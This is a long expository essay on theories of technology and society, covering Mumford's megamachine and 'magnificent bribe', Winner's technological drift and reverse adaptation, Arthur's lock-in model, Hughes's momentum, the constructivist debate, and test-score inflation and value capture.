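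The modern megamachine differs from the ancient one mainly in that machines have replaced many of its human parts. Engines replaced the men on the ropes, electrical communication replaced the messengers, and automatic controls took over much of the work of operators and overseers. A few officers in an underground control room could do the killing that had once required an army. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) thought this cured the ancient system's worst weakness, its dependence on people who might disobey. By 1970 he was imagining that the king would be replaced as well. In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Loeb recounts Mumford's forecast that a central computer would take the supreme position, watch everyone and punish every act of disobedience.

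Mumford sometimes wrote as if people were no longer involved, but in *The First Megamachine* he says that automated factories merely conceal the people they still need. Workers have to repair the equipment and supply the fuel, and they can go on strike.

### Two kinds of technics

In his short 1964 essay, Mumford argues that two kinds of technics have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Authoritarian technics centres on the system and is powerful but unstable. It began with the work gangs, armies and officials of the first kings. Democratic technics, which Mumford wanted to save, rests mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may use machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer directs them. It achieves less, but it spreads widely and recovers easily from disaster. Mumford points out that workshops and farmyards kept some independence even under the harshest rulers, citing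 the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of Athens.

The Athenian example shows a weakness in the contrast. Some Athenian potteries used slaves, so their small scale and high skill did not give every worker a say. A city's water supply is a large technical system, but voters can dismiss the people who run it. Mumford tends to assume that three separate questions have the same answer: whether a technology is small, whether the person using it directs the work, and whether the people it affects can overrule its managers.

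Mumford's remedy is more moderate than his rhetoric. He wants to keep the advantages of modern technics but cut the system back until people can intervene in it and use it for their own purposes. He suggests redesigning cities for walkers and returning some of the initiative in childbirth from the hospital to the mother. He also cites the astronaut John Glenn, who had to take over to save himself when his automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit. Mumford concludes that a system should be designed so that people can take control when it fails.

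### The magnificent bribe

Ancient rulers relied heavily on punishment. Mumford argues that modern people submit with much less of it because they get a share of the goods, an arrangement he calls "a magnificent bribe". Ordinary households now have food, transport, medical care and entertainment that even the rich once lacked. In return, according to Mumford, they must take everything the system offers, in the quantities it requires, and ask for nothing it does not provide.

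The bribe needs a surplus large enough to share, large organisations that control its distribution, and people who are losing other ways of getting the same things. The goods at first give people less reason to resist, and later give them more to lose by resisting. Suppose an electricity company wants to dam a valley and promises the farmers cheap power. Most of them drop their objections and buy electric stoves and pumps. Ten years later nobody has a working wood stove or hand pump. When the company proposes a second dam, its opponents have to ask their neighbours to risk the electricity they use every day.

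Loeb calls the later stage "megatechnic blackmail". His example is Facebook, which people joined because it offered them something and then stayed on because leaving would cut them off from their friends. By then, users may stay even if they know all about the harms.

The bribe can fail if the supply of goods runs short, or if the costs become too obvious, as when the valley's farmers see that their river has no fish. It can also fail if people can get the goods without accepting the condition, for instance if the farmers form a cooperative and build a small turbine of their own. This last possibility weakens Mumford's argument most, because he says that once people opt for the system they have no further choice. Americans in the 1950s and 1960s bought cars and refrigerators while campaigning against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned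 in 1963. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and people did not have to give up their consumer goods in return. Mumford could reply that the bombs remained and that testing moved underground, but people had still rejected some of the system's conditions while keeping its goods.

A bribe also suggests someone who offers it, and Mumford is vague about who this is. Manufacturers sell refrigerators to make money, and politicians promise hospitals to win votes. Their customers and voters may become more docile as a result, but that doesn't explain why the goods are on offer. In some cases pacification was the purpose. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The plan failed to do this, and by 1912 the Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament. In 1914, however,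 they voted to fund the war, and some historians think that social insurance had helped give their supporters a stake in the state, which would have made their opposition milder.

In 1970 a historian writing in The New York Review of Books attacked the other half of Mumford's account, his estimate of what people gain. Mumford was sure that waste, pollution and war had cancelled much of the benefit of modern technology. The historian replied that most people in the world believed the opposite, with good reason, because no preindustrial society had been able to abolish famine or early death on a large scale for long. "Bribe" is a poor word for a sensible exchange such as a parent accepting a vaccine. It fits better where people would refuse the condition if they could have the goods without it. Mumford could add that the system creates many of the wants it satisfies, but he would need evidence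 for that too.

Mumford says that the modern megamachine substitutes rewards for punishments, which implies that the ancient one relied mainly on fear. But if residents of the pyramid town excavated at Giza ate beef while provincial villages went without, rewards also held the first megamachine together. The bribe is then a more general mechanism than Mumford realised, and ancient and modern rule differ only in degree.

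### Where Mumford parts from Ellul

Ellul also thought that modern life compensates people for living among machines, but he disagreed with Mumford about what drives the process. For Ellul, the search for the most efficient method leaves a government minister nothing to decide. Mumford's history begins with a ruler who wants something, which may be absurd. Efficiency may explain why Khufu's men used sledges to move stone, but not why anyone should move millions of blocks to bury one man. Mumford thought that nuclear arsenals and space rockets were also products of careful methods used for irrational aims.

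If command and belief hold the megamachine together, people can undo it by withdrawing their belief. Mumford thought the first megamachine's one lasting contribution was the myth that such a machine was irresistible and, for those who did not oppose it, beneficial. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the machine looks to people who accept the myth. In *Technics and (para)praxis*, Swer (2004) calls Mumford a technological voluntarist, someone who puts human will before technology. In Swer's reading, people seem to lose control of their technology only when they have lost control of themselves.

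Some of Mumford's own sentences are hard to reconcile with this. In the 1964 essay, he says that authority now lies in the system itself and that even its managers and scientists are "trapped by the very perfection of the organization they have invented," which Ellul could have written. Mumford's position differs from Ellul's only if the managers are trapped by their own compulsions, as Mumford says elsewhere in the essay, and could act differently if they came to see things differently.

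Critics found Mumford's way out unconvincing. In the 1970 book he wrote that "the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically" once people choose to leave. The New York Review of Books reviewer said this did not work even as rhetoric. Swer reports two further objections. Rosalind Williams, a historian of technology, said the systems were real even if the myths were empty, and Robert Casillo asked where anyone could withdraw to when the megamachine was everywhere. Swer replies that Mumford meant private withdrawal only as a first step. People would then develop a new shared picture of the world, which Mumford called an *idolum*, and rebuild their surroundings to match it.

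This still leaves out a step. A soldier who no longer believes in the regime may go on obeying because he expects the soldier beside him to obey. Many East Germans had stopped believing in their ruling party years before 1989, yet it stayed in power. It fell after crowds in Leipzig found that the police would not fire on them and it became clear that Moscow would not send troops. Disbelief probably helped, but the regime lost control when people saw one another disobey and survive. Mumford's claim is much stronger if it is about people withdrawing their obedience together and in public.

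It also conflicts with what he says about automation. If rulers replace disobedient people with machines, they need fewer people's consent, so public disbelief threatens them less and they have less reason to offer the bribe. Police who refuse to fire can bring down a government only while it depends on police. Writers on AI have taken up this worry, but it was already implicit in Mumford's 1964 essay, and he does not resolve it when he expresses his later hopes.

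### Is it more than a bureaucracy?

The socialist writer Michael Harrington, reviewing the first volume, said that Mumford's theory "either asserts too little or too much." If it means only that large societies divide labour and arrange it in ranks, historians had long known that and didn't need a new word for it. If it means that the pharaoh's technology and President Johnson's were the same sort of thing, it overlooks the differences. Harrington pointed to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued that building rockets gave the American government an excuse to subsidise revolutionary new technology. Building pyramids did nothing comparable. According to Swer, Leo Marx also objected that Mumford never properly explained how the pattern got from the minds of ancient Egyptians to those of modern planners. Two organisations may resemble each other because they face similar problems,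 even if neither descends from the other.

The best reply is that bureaucracy is only one part of what Mumford describes. He treats it as the link between rulers and the armies and labour forces that carry out their orders. A pensions office is a bureaucracy, but it has no secret knowledge and no labour force to drill, and few people regard its purpose as sacred. The Manhattan Project had secret knowledge and a labour force that did not know what it was making. Calling the project a state bureaucracy accounts for how orders and files moved through it, but not for why so many scientists accepted its goal or why hardly any of them left once Germany was no longer a threat.

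Mumford's account also implies something that a theory of bureaucracy does not. If disobedience is the old system's chief weakness, managers should sometimes replace people with machines to gain control, even when the machines save no money. The historian David Noble thought he had found an example in American machine shops after the Second World War. One way to automate a machine tool was to record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back. Another was to have engineers write the instructions in an office and feed them in on tape. The Air Force funded the development of the second method, and Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control of the work away from the machinists. Other historians say that the Air Force needed complicated aircraft parts that the recording method could not easily produce. If they are right, that need is enough to explain the choice,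 and the case is not evidence for the megamachine.

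## How early technical choices become hard to reverse

Ellul and Mumford mainly explain why people adopt a technology. But a technology may also be hard to give up, even if people regret adopting it and nobody orders them to keep it. Winner describes two ways this happens, technological drift and the technological imperative. Economists and historians have described similar processes, some with formal models. Sociologists have objected that such accounts underestimate how much people continue to make choices about a technology after adopting it.

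### Drift among the reindeer herders

In the 1960s a schoolteacher in Sevettijärvi, in the far north of Finland, began using a snowmobile on fishing trips. The local Skolt Sami, who lived by herding reindeer, soon bought snowmobiles to replace their skis and sledges. Winner describes the effects, drawing on a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. Herders could now round up the animals in a single fast operation, so they stopped spending the winter with them, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Many families sold animals to pay for snowmobiles and their upkeep, until they had to give up herding. The community, which had had few differences of rank, soon became clearly divided between those who had gained from the change and those who had lost.

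Each herder had a good reason to buy a snowmobile, but nobody chose the society that resulted. Winner calls this technological drift, in which many people act deliberately but together produce an outcome none of them intended. Once the reindeer were wild, only organised teams on snowmobiles could catch them, so a herder who went back to skis would have lost his animals.

Winner thinks drift is a problem for democratic theory. American political scientists such as Robert Dahl pictured democracy as a contest between groups that organise to protect their members' interests. But people can't organise against an effect they don't foresee. By the time the Skolt families who lost their herds had a common grievance, they could ask for little more than compensation. Winner calls this sort of politics "barndoor closure".

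Winner accepts that some effects of technology are impossible to foresee, as writers since ancient Greece have said of all human action. But he thinks people could easily have predicted others, such as the rising noise in cities. He calls unintended consequences "not not intended", meaning that nobody planned them and nobody planned to prevent them either. People welcome the uses of an invention that its makers never thought of, and put up with the harms as the price of progress. He calls this "a voluntary determinism".

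If people could have foreseen a harm, they can make rules to look for it next time. After thalidomide injured thousands of babies, for example, the United States began in 1962 to require companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. But Winner doubted that more research would cure drift, and the Skolt case supports him. A drug trial works because the effects appear in individual patients. A trial of one snowmobile would have shown only a faster way to reach the reindeer, because the harm came once most herders had one.

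### Devices that need other devices

The technological imperative is the demand that people supply whatever a technology needs to work. A car needs roads, fuel and mechanics. A new technology can also create a shortage of something nobody had thought of as a resource. Winner points out that hearts were not scarce until surgeons could transplant them.

The supporting devices also require support. Winner takes his main example from the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed power, which meant coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and ironworks needed more coal. Moving all this coal and iron required railways, which used still more iron. Ellul describes the same process with his idea of linking, but Winner also explains why people continue it. Someone who wants a result and has settled on a means must supply everything the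 means requires, or the money they have spent will be wasted.

Suppose a supermarket opens on a town's ring road. It needs refrigerated lorries, and its customers need cars and refrigerators. The corner shops close because people buy a week's food at a time. If the council later wants to close the ring road, it has to work out how people will get food. Nobody voted to make the town's food supply depend on that road, but a councillor who proposes closing it will seem irresponsible.

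Winner thinks this gives the imperative a moral force. If people depend on electricity, anyone who opposes a new power station seems stupid or malicious, because society must build as many as it needs. But that "need" can be only a forecast. In the early 1970s, American electricity companies expected demand to keep doubling every ten years and ordered nuclear reactors to match. Prices then rose, demand grew much more slowly, and the companies cancelled more than a hundred reactors. The grid did not fail for lack of them. Supply still had to match demand, but people could achieve that by using less.

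### Apraxia

In medicine, apraxia is an inability to perform coordinated movements. Winner borrows the word for what happens when an important link in a technical system fails and the whole system stops or falls into chaos. One of his examples is the blackout of November 1965. It began when a relay in Ontario, set to trip at too low a load, disconnected a power line that was still within its capacity. The current shifted to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn, and some 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power within minutes.

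According to Winner, fear of such breakdowns, which he calls apraxia, makes people reluctant to change anything. Planners treat interference by outsiders as dangerous, and critics of the system see apraxia as the final barrier to arranging things differently. He compares apraxia to the state of nature in Hobbes, a condition so horrible that people accept a ruler to avoid it.

But the same dependence gives power to anyone who can block a link. In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers blockaded oil refineries and depots to protest against fuel taxes. Within a week most petrol stations had run dry, and hospitals were cancelling operations. The protesters went home, and two months later the government announced a freeze on fuel duty. The danger of apraxia also depends on how much spare capacity a system has, which is partly a human choice. For example, a hospital can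 survive a power cut if someone has decided to pay for a generator.

### Lock-in with numbers

Economists have shown that a choice can become hard to reverse even without a chain of supporting devices. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. If slightly more of them happen to drive on the left, the left becomes safer, and soon everyone drives there. Four leading journals turned the theory down before Arthur published its best-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

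In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 5, while the other half value A at 5 and B at 10. Each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because it becomes easier to find someone to repair it. At first, all the buyers follow their own taste. The table shows what happens to a buyer who prefers B as A gets ahead.

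| Bought so far | A's lead | Value of A to this buyer | Value of B to this buyer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of A, 4 of B | 0 | 9 | 14 | B |
| 9 of A, 5 of B | 4 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 13 of A, 7 of B | 6 | 18 | 17 | A |
| 63 of A, 7 of B | 56 | 68 | 17 | A |

Once technology A leads technology B by more than five buyers, even people who prefer B buy A, so the lead can only grow and A is locked in. At a lead of exactly five, people who prefer B are indifferent. If they still buy B, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like the difference between the number of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. On average, it takes 36 buyers for one technology to get six ahead. A technology that leads by three has a 75 per cent chance of winning.

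Arthur's model also shows why small subsidies fail after lock-in. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring buyers who prefer B back to it when A leads by 6, but the subsidy has to exceed 51 when A leads by 56. The required subsidy rises with every sale.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each purchase of B adds 2 to its value, while each purchase of A still adds only 1. If the first six buyers all prefer A, which has a one in 64 chance, the next B-lover gets 11 from A and 10 from B, and A wins for good. Although each buyer makes the best choice available at the time, after a hundred purchases A is worth at most 110 to anyone, whereas B would have been worth at least 205 if everyone had bought it.

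This result depends on the benefits of popularity growing large enough to outweigh people's tastes. If popularity could never add more than 4 to a technology's value, a B-lover would get at most 9 from A, and both technologies would stay in use.

It is also hard to find clear cases in which the worse technology won. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder as examples. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak and came partly from tests that involved Dvorak himself. Many video recorder buyers cared about recording time, and VHS tapes could record for longer than those of its rival, Betamax.

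Lock-in can also end. Arthur mentions that steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the first cars. Petrol won, but in 2024 nearly nine in ten new cars sold in Norway ran on batteries alone. The Norwegian government had exempted electric cars from heavy taxes for years, which fits Arthur's point that a small subsidy would not be enough. Batteries had also improved greatly because people wanted phones and laptops. Arthur's model leaves out this way of catching up, because in it a technology improves only when people in the same market buy it.

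### Momentum in the German chemical industry

The historian Thomas Hughes had described a related process in 1969, in an article on hydrogenation, the use of hydrogen under high pressure to make chemicals. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a plant that made ammonia this way for fertiliser. During the First World War the ammonia went into explosives, and BASF built a much larger plant at Leuna. After the war, the company had expensive equipment and a staff of engineers and chemists who knew how to use it. They used their methods to make methanol in 1923 and then to make petrol from coal.

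By the time Leuna began producing petrol in 1927, BASF had merged with other firms to form IG Farben. Its managers expected oil to become scarce. Instead, prospectors found more of it, the Depression cut demand, and Leuna's petrol cost far more than imported petrol. IG Farben had already invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract with Hitler's government, which guaranteed a price and a market for the petrol while the company enlarged the plant. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* says the coal hydrogenation plants "kept Germany fighting" in the Second World War.

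Hughes called the force behind this history technological momentum. A large technical system has mass, in the form of equipment, money and people with specialised skills, and a direction, set by what those people know how to do. Germany had plenty of coal and little oil, and Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, says that its scientists and engineers wanted to ensure that it would never be without petroleum. Hitler wanted fuel for a war, and IG Farben, which had a loss-making plant, was ready to supply it. Hughes thought momentum was one of the reasons the company cooperated with the Nazis.

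"Momentum" is shorthand for the reasons people have to keep a plant running, such as jobs, pensions, reputations and unpaid debts. Unlike a moving train, which keeps going for a while if nobody does anything, a chemical plant soon stops unless people keep buying coal and paying wages. IG Farben might have closed the plant if no government had been willing to pay for the petrol. After 1945, Allied restrictions and cheap oil ended most coal hydrogenation in West Germany, and owners converted some of the plants to refine crude oil.

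Momentum is less final than some writers suggest. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* links it to path dependence, which it takes to mean that nobody can return to a rejected alternative. Its example is the electricity industry, which kept its huge central generators even as solar power was proving efficient. But solar panels now account for more than half of the generating capacity added worldwide each year. Many are in large solar farms connected to the old grid, so the industry has been able to change its generators while keeping much of its network.

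### The constructivist objection

In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians argued that accounts like these start too late. By the time a technology looks fixed, people have already settled disputes about what it is for, and its later history makes the outcome seem inevitable. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) applied to machines a rule from the sociology of science, that one should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, "it worked better" does not explain why a design won, because people may disagree about what counts as working.

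Pinch and Bijker's main technical example is the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, so a larger wheel meant more speed. Athletic young men admired it for its speed and danger, whereas many women and older men thought it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that the same object was in effect a working machine for one social group and a failed one for another. Designers tried many alternatives, including tricycles and smaller wheels. When air-filled tyres appeared in 1888, supporters presented them as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem. The racers accepted the tyres as a way to go faster after cyclists using them began to win races. Pinch and Bijker use "closure" for the point when such disagreements end and one design comes to seem obvious.

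This is a good argument against treating earlier bicycles as steps toward the modern one. But the bicycle's history also shows how a design choice becomes hard to reverse. In 1933 a cyclist lying back on a recumbent bicycle broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour. The following year the sport's governing body excluded such machines from its races, which helped keep the upright design standard.

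Noble's account of numerical control, the running of machine tools from coded instructions, also supports the constructivists. He argues that managers chose it partly to take control away from machinists. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of notes on one of his essays, General Electric had the rival recording method working by 1947. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. In *Forces of Production*, Noble argues that the Air Force also created the market for the machines. According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, another rival method, Specialmatic, never got a chance.

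Noble's case shows that Arthur's model assumes no one has the power to promote one technology over another. In the numerical example, a customer who bought six units of A before anyone else arrived would ensure that A won. An economist who saw only the later sales might attribute A's success to chance, even though a powerful buyer had decided it.

The competing explanation, that the Air Force needed complicated parts, has some support. A 1958 article reprinted in ASME's *VAULT // 1958* reports that aircraft makers wanted to cut whole sections from solid metal instead of riveting parts together. In an exchange with Fallows about Noble's book, Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, said that the aerospace factories Noble studied made up fewer than 10 per cent of installations. He thought the new method made the work more skilled in the small workshops that used most of the machines.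 If he was right, the Air Force helped to fix the choice of machine but did not determine who would control the work.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that when several designs would work, engineers can't choose between them on technical grounds alone, so the choice is political and favours some people's interests over others'. Later engineers learn the chosen design as good practice and forget that anyone chose it. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Explosions killed thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, while owners resisted the cost of safer boilers. In 1852 Congress imposed strict inspections and testing, and safety became part of what engineers meant by a proper boiler. Feenberg wants the public to take part openly in such decisions. In *Critical Constructivism* he says his approach combines the study of particular designs and controversies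 with older philosophical criticism of technological civilisation as a whole.

### Winner opens the black box

Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, contrasts Feenberg, who builds on constructivism, with Winner, who attacks it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), Winner accepted the idea that society shapes technology as a corrective to naive determinism, but warned that, taken literally, it suggests that "technical things do not matter at all." He attacked constructivism in a 1993 article adapted from a presidential speech. AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* summarises the article. Constructivists had promised to open the "black box", a device that people use without looking inside, but Winner thought they had found very little there.

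He complained that they studied where technologies come from and neglected what happens to the people who live with them. A history of the snowmobile that ended when the Skolts agreed it was a good machine would leave out the effects that mattered to them. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A researcher who follows the people arguing over a design will overlook those nobody consulted, and may miss the options that powerful people kept off the agenda. He had made the same criticism of Dahl's theory of democracy, since the people who lose from drift often do not form a group until years after the design is settled.

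Winner also complained that constructivists ignored deeper economic and cultural patterns and avoided saying whether a technology was good or bad. His critics partly conceded both points. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, a reply to Winner, grants that most constructivists had not focused on such judgements. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a paper on the role of social structure, notes that the founders of the approach had also criticised its neglect of structure.

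Winner's criticism is less fair to Noble and Feenberg, who both wrote about power and said what they thought was wrong. It is also a little unfair to the bicycle study, which counted women and even opponents of cycling among the relevant groups. But he was right that explaining how people settled on a design does not explain how hard it will be for later generations to change it.

### Are systems open when young and rigid when old?

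In a 1994 essay, Hughes proposed a compromise between constructivists and determinists. He thought constructivists were better at explaining young technical systems, which society can still shape, and determinists at explaining mature ones, which do more to shape society. But in the *American Heritage* interview "We Get the Technology We Deserve", he rejects the picture of technology as a juggernaut and points to the small-town councils that held up electrification in Victorian England for years.

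The compromise fits most of the evidence. As a system ages, it gains users, specialised staff and supporting equipment, all of which make it harder to change. The compromise also explains a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change.

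But only a few people may be able to shape a system even when it is young. American machinists had little say in numerical control when it was new, because the Air Force was paying for it. And some mature systems are easy to change. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of Swedish voters wanted to keep driving on the left. The government switched to the right anyway, early one Sunday morning in September 1967, after replacing road signs and buying or converting thousands of buses. The switch reversed the kind of lock-in seen on Arthur's island by having all drivers change sides at once, which none could safely have done alone.

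A technology's age is only a rough guide to how hard it is to replace. The difficulty depends more on how much other equipment people would have to replace, who would lose money, and whether the people who have to change can do it together. Norwegian drivers who gave up petrol could keep using the same roads, and they were going to replace their old cars eventually. Offices got rid of their typewriters within about twenty years of the personal computer's arrival, although the typewriter was a century old and millions of people had trained on it. The QWERTY layout survived because keeping it on the new keyboards cost nothing, and a different layout would have required all those typists to learn again.

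## How people's aims come to fit the available means

A technology that fails to meet people's goals can also survive because they revise the goals until it meets them. Winner calls this reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means."

One of Winner's examples is speed reading. Evelyn Wood, an American teacher, sold courses in "reading dynamics" that promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Someone might take the course to get through reports at the office. If they then read novels the same way and are pleased mainly by how fast they finish, what they want from reading has changed. Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read, which would be a waste of time to someone who judges reading by its speed.

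### Where the adjustment begins

Most people only "utilize" a large system, in Winner's sense, because they encounter it at the last stage, as consumers. He finds important cases of reverse adaptation one stage earlier, among the people who operate the system. A clerk who sends out two hundred electricity bills a day did not decide what the electricity is for and never sees who benefits. Speed and accuracy are the only standards the clerk has for judging a day's work. These standards suit billing, but in Winner's account the clerk gets used to them and starts applying them to holidays, friendships and learning.

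Winner admits that people might keep work separate from the rest of life by heroic efforts, but doubts that this could last. Yet people also react against their work. A clerk who has had to meet targets all week may take up gardening because nobody times it. In 1960 the sociologist Harold Wilensky described both this reaction and the habit of carrying work routines home. Winner gives no evidence that the second is more common.

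### Personality and situation

Winner finds two explanations in the literature for why the standards of technical work prevail over others. One concerns personality. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people in the 1960s, thought that families and schools were training children more and more systematically in problem-solving, measurement and self-control. He called the result the "technological ego" and thought it suppressed playfulness, fantasy and feeling, so that an adult might feel uneasy doing anything with no result to show for it. Nobody else then has to enforce the standards. Ellul counted himself among the people this process had shaped, and Winner adds that understanding the process does not free anyone from it.

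Keniston's subjects show that this pressure was painful, but also that it did not always work. They had grown up under it and rejected much of what it was meant to prepare them for.

The other explanation concerns the settings in which people make decisions. Suppose a town library has to close one day a week, and its committee receives a table of loans per hour. The librarian knows that several lonely pensioners spend their Mondays there but borrow no books. She tells the committee, which sympathises but still closes the library on Mondays. The next year she brings a count of visitors. Ellul's account of automatism describes the same kind of meeting. Winner, following Ellul, thinks such meetings happen because everyone assumes the goal is already clear. People still talk about happiness, liberty or justice, but they don't discuss what those words mean. They argue only about methods, which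 they know how to compare.

If only the situation is at fault, the librarian still wants what she always wanted and will say so when the committee gives her a chance. If her personality has changed, she will think that more visitors make a library better, and changing the agenda will have no effect. Winner thinks personality and situation reinforce each other. That is plausible, but it also means that what people say in meetings is poor evidence of what they want.

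### From a wish to a network

Everyday needs can narrow in a similar way. Winner says the wish to move about becomes a wish for a car, the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a stove, a refrigerator and a convenient supermarket. The technological imperative then gives people a stake in whatever these technologies depend on, so someone who drives to work will object if the council closes the car park. Winner writes that he votes for the whole network of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, whenever he switches on his electric typewriter.

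Switching on an electric typewriter is not much like voting for the power company, because Winner had no other company to choose. He could type all day and still support a politician who promised to break the company up. But the typewriter gives him an interest in keeping the power on, and that may be enough to make him cautious about changing the network, whatever he thinks of it.

An aim changes more when officials define it in terms of the means used to pursue it. American traffic engineers have long graded roads from A to F by how freely vehicles move. California used these grades in environmental reviews, so a bus lane that slowed cars could count as harming the environment. In these reviews, mobility had come to mean the movement of cars. In 2013 the state legislature ordered a change, and since 2020 the reviews have instead considered how much extra driving a project causes. The old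 measure had lasted for decades, but people still recognized its flaws and replaced it.

### What school tests measure

Every technique of measurement records only some things, and people who want a good result have to adapt to it. Winner's example is the computer-scored college entrance exam, which could register only what a student showed by marking squares with a pencil in about four hours. Many students spent much of their last school year practising for it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the exam required it. Winner concludes that such measures become "purely self-fulfilling". Schools teach what the test covers, and good scores then seem to show that they teach well.

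Kentucky later tried to build a test that teachers could safely teach to. The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), introduced in 1992, included written answers and portfolios of pupils' work. According to Education Week (1998), teachers could earn bonuses if results improved, and schools could face outside intervention if they did not. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that by 1997 scores had risen in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools.

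In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of this improvement was real learning. They reasoned that pupils who had become better readers should also do better on a different reading test, so they compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils take and that carries no rewards or penalties for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the 1992 distribution to about the 77th percentile. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In mathematics both sets of scores rose between 1992 and 1996, but the KIRIS gains were about four times as large.

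Some of the learning was real, though it appeared later. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the increase held up after a researcher checked whether the state's exclusion of pupils with disabilities explained it.

The Kentucky case also suggests that Winner blamed the pencil-marked squares too much. In Education Week (2008), Koretz listed KIRIS among the most serious examples of score inflation, even though the state had based the test on its own learning standards. He explained that scores can become inflated whenever teachers can predict what a test will be like. If a question about fractions always takes the same form, pupils can practise that form and neglect the rest of the topic. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (2005), Koretz recommended attainable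 targets, several different measures and a larger role for professional judgement.

Phelps disputes this explanation in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. In the 1980s nearly every American state reported test scores above the national average, which critics named the "Lake Wobegon effect" after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps points to cheating by educators and says there is little evidence that teaching to the test inflates scores. He complains that this evidence includes a study of an unnamed school district that used unnamed tests.

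More recently, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared two-year changes on state tests and on NAEP across many states, using 628 pairs of results from 2009 to 2024 and leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years, against 0.014 on NAEP. The typical error in a single state's NAEP results is about 0.04 standard deviations, far too small to have hidden a real gain of the size Kentucky reported. The average gap between state and NAEP gains is much smaller than Kentucky's, and it disappeared between 2011 and 2013. reardon, Ho and Min do not attribute it to score inflation alone, because pupils may have made progress on material that the state tests cover and NAEP does not.

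These comparisons count against the description "purely self-fulfilling", since a second test could reveal what the first had missed. They reveal little about whether teachers' own aims had changed. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers, who attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. The teachers had adapted to the test, but they still distinguished higher scores from better education.

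### Campbell's law and value capture

The psychologist Donald Campbell described this kind of pressure in 1976. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more others will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The law adds to Winner's account the prediction that distortion will grow with the rewards and penalties attached to a measure. It also explains why the national NAEP test was a useful check on Kentucky's KIRIS test, since the state's teachers had no bonus to gain from NAEP.

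Campbell's law can hold even when nobody's values change. If officials judge a school by the share of pupils who pass, its teachers gain most by helping pupils just below the pass mark, even if they care equally about every pupil. American teachers call these pupils "bubble kids". According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook on testing, there is some evidence that schools commonly target them, though the effect on what pupils learn is unclear.

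In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) examines cases where people's values do change. He starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device presents that person with a simpler version, often a number. The person does not adapt this version to their own life, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits, and who cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

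C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes value capture from bad incentives by looking at American law schools after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools dropped distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because a lower rank meant fewer applicants and donations. Administrators might have done this without any change in their values. But many applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself, and took "best" to mean highest on the list instead of working out what they wanted from a legal career. It is difficult to prove that the ranking shaped applicants' values, because employers also look at rankings, so an ambitious student with quite different values might make the same choice.

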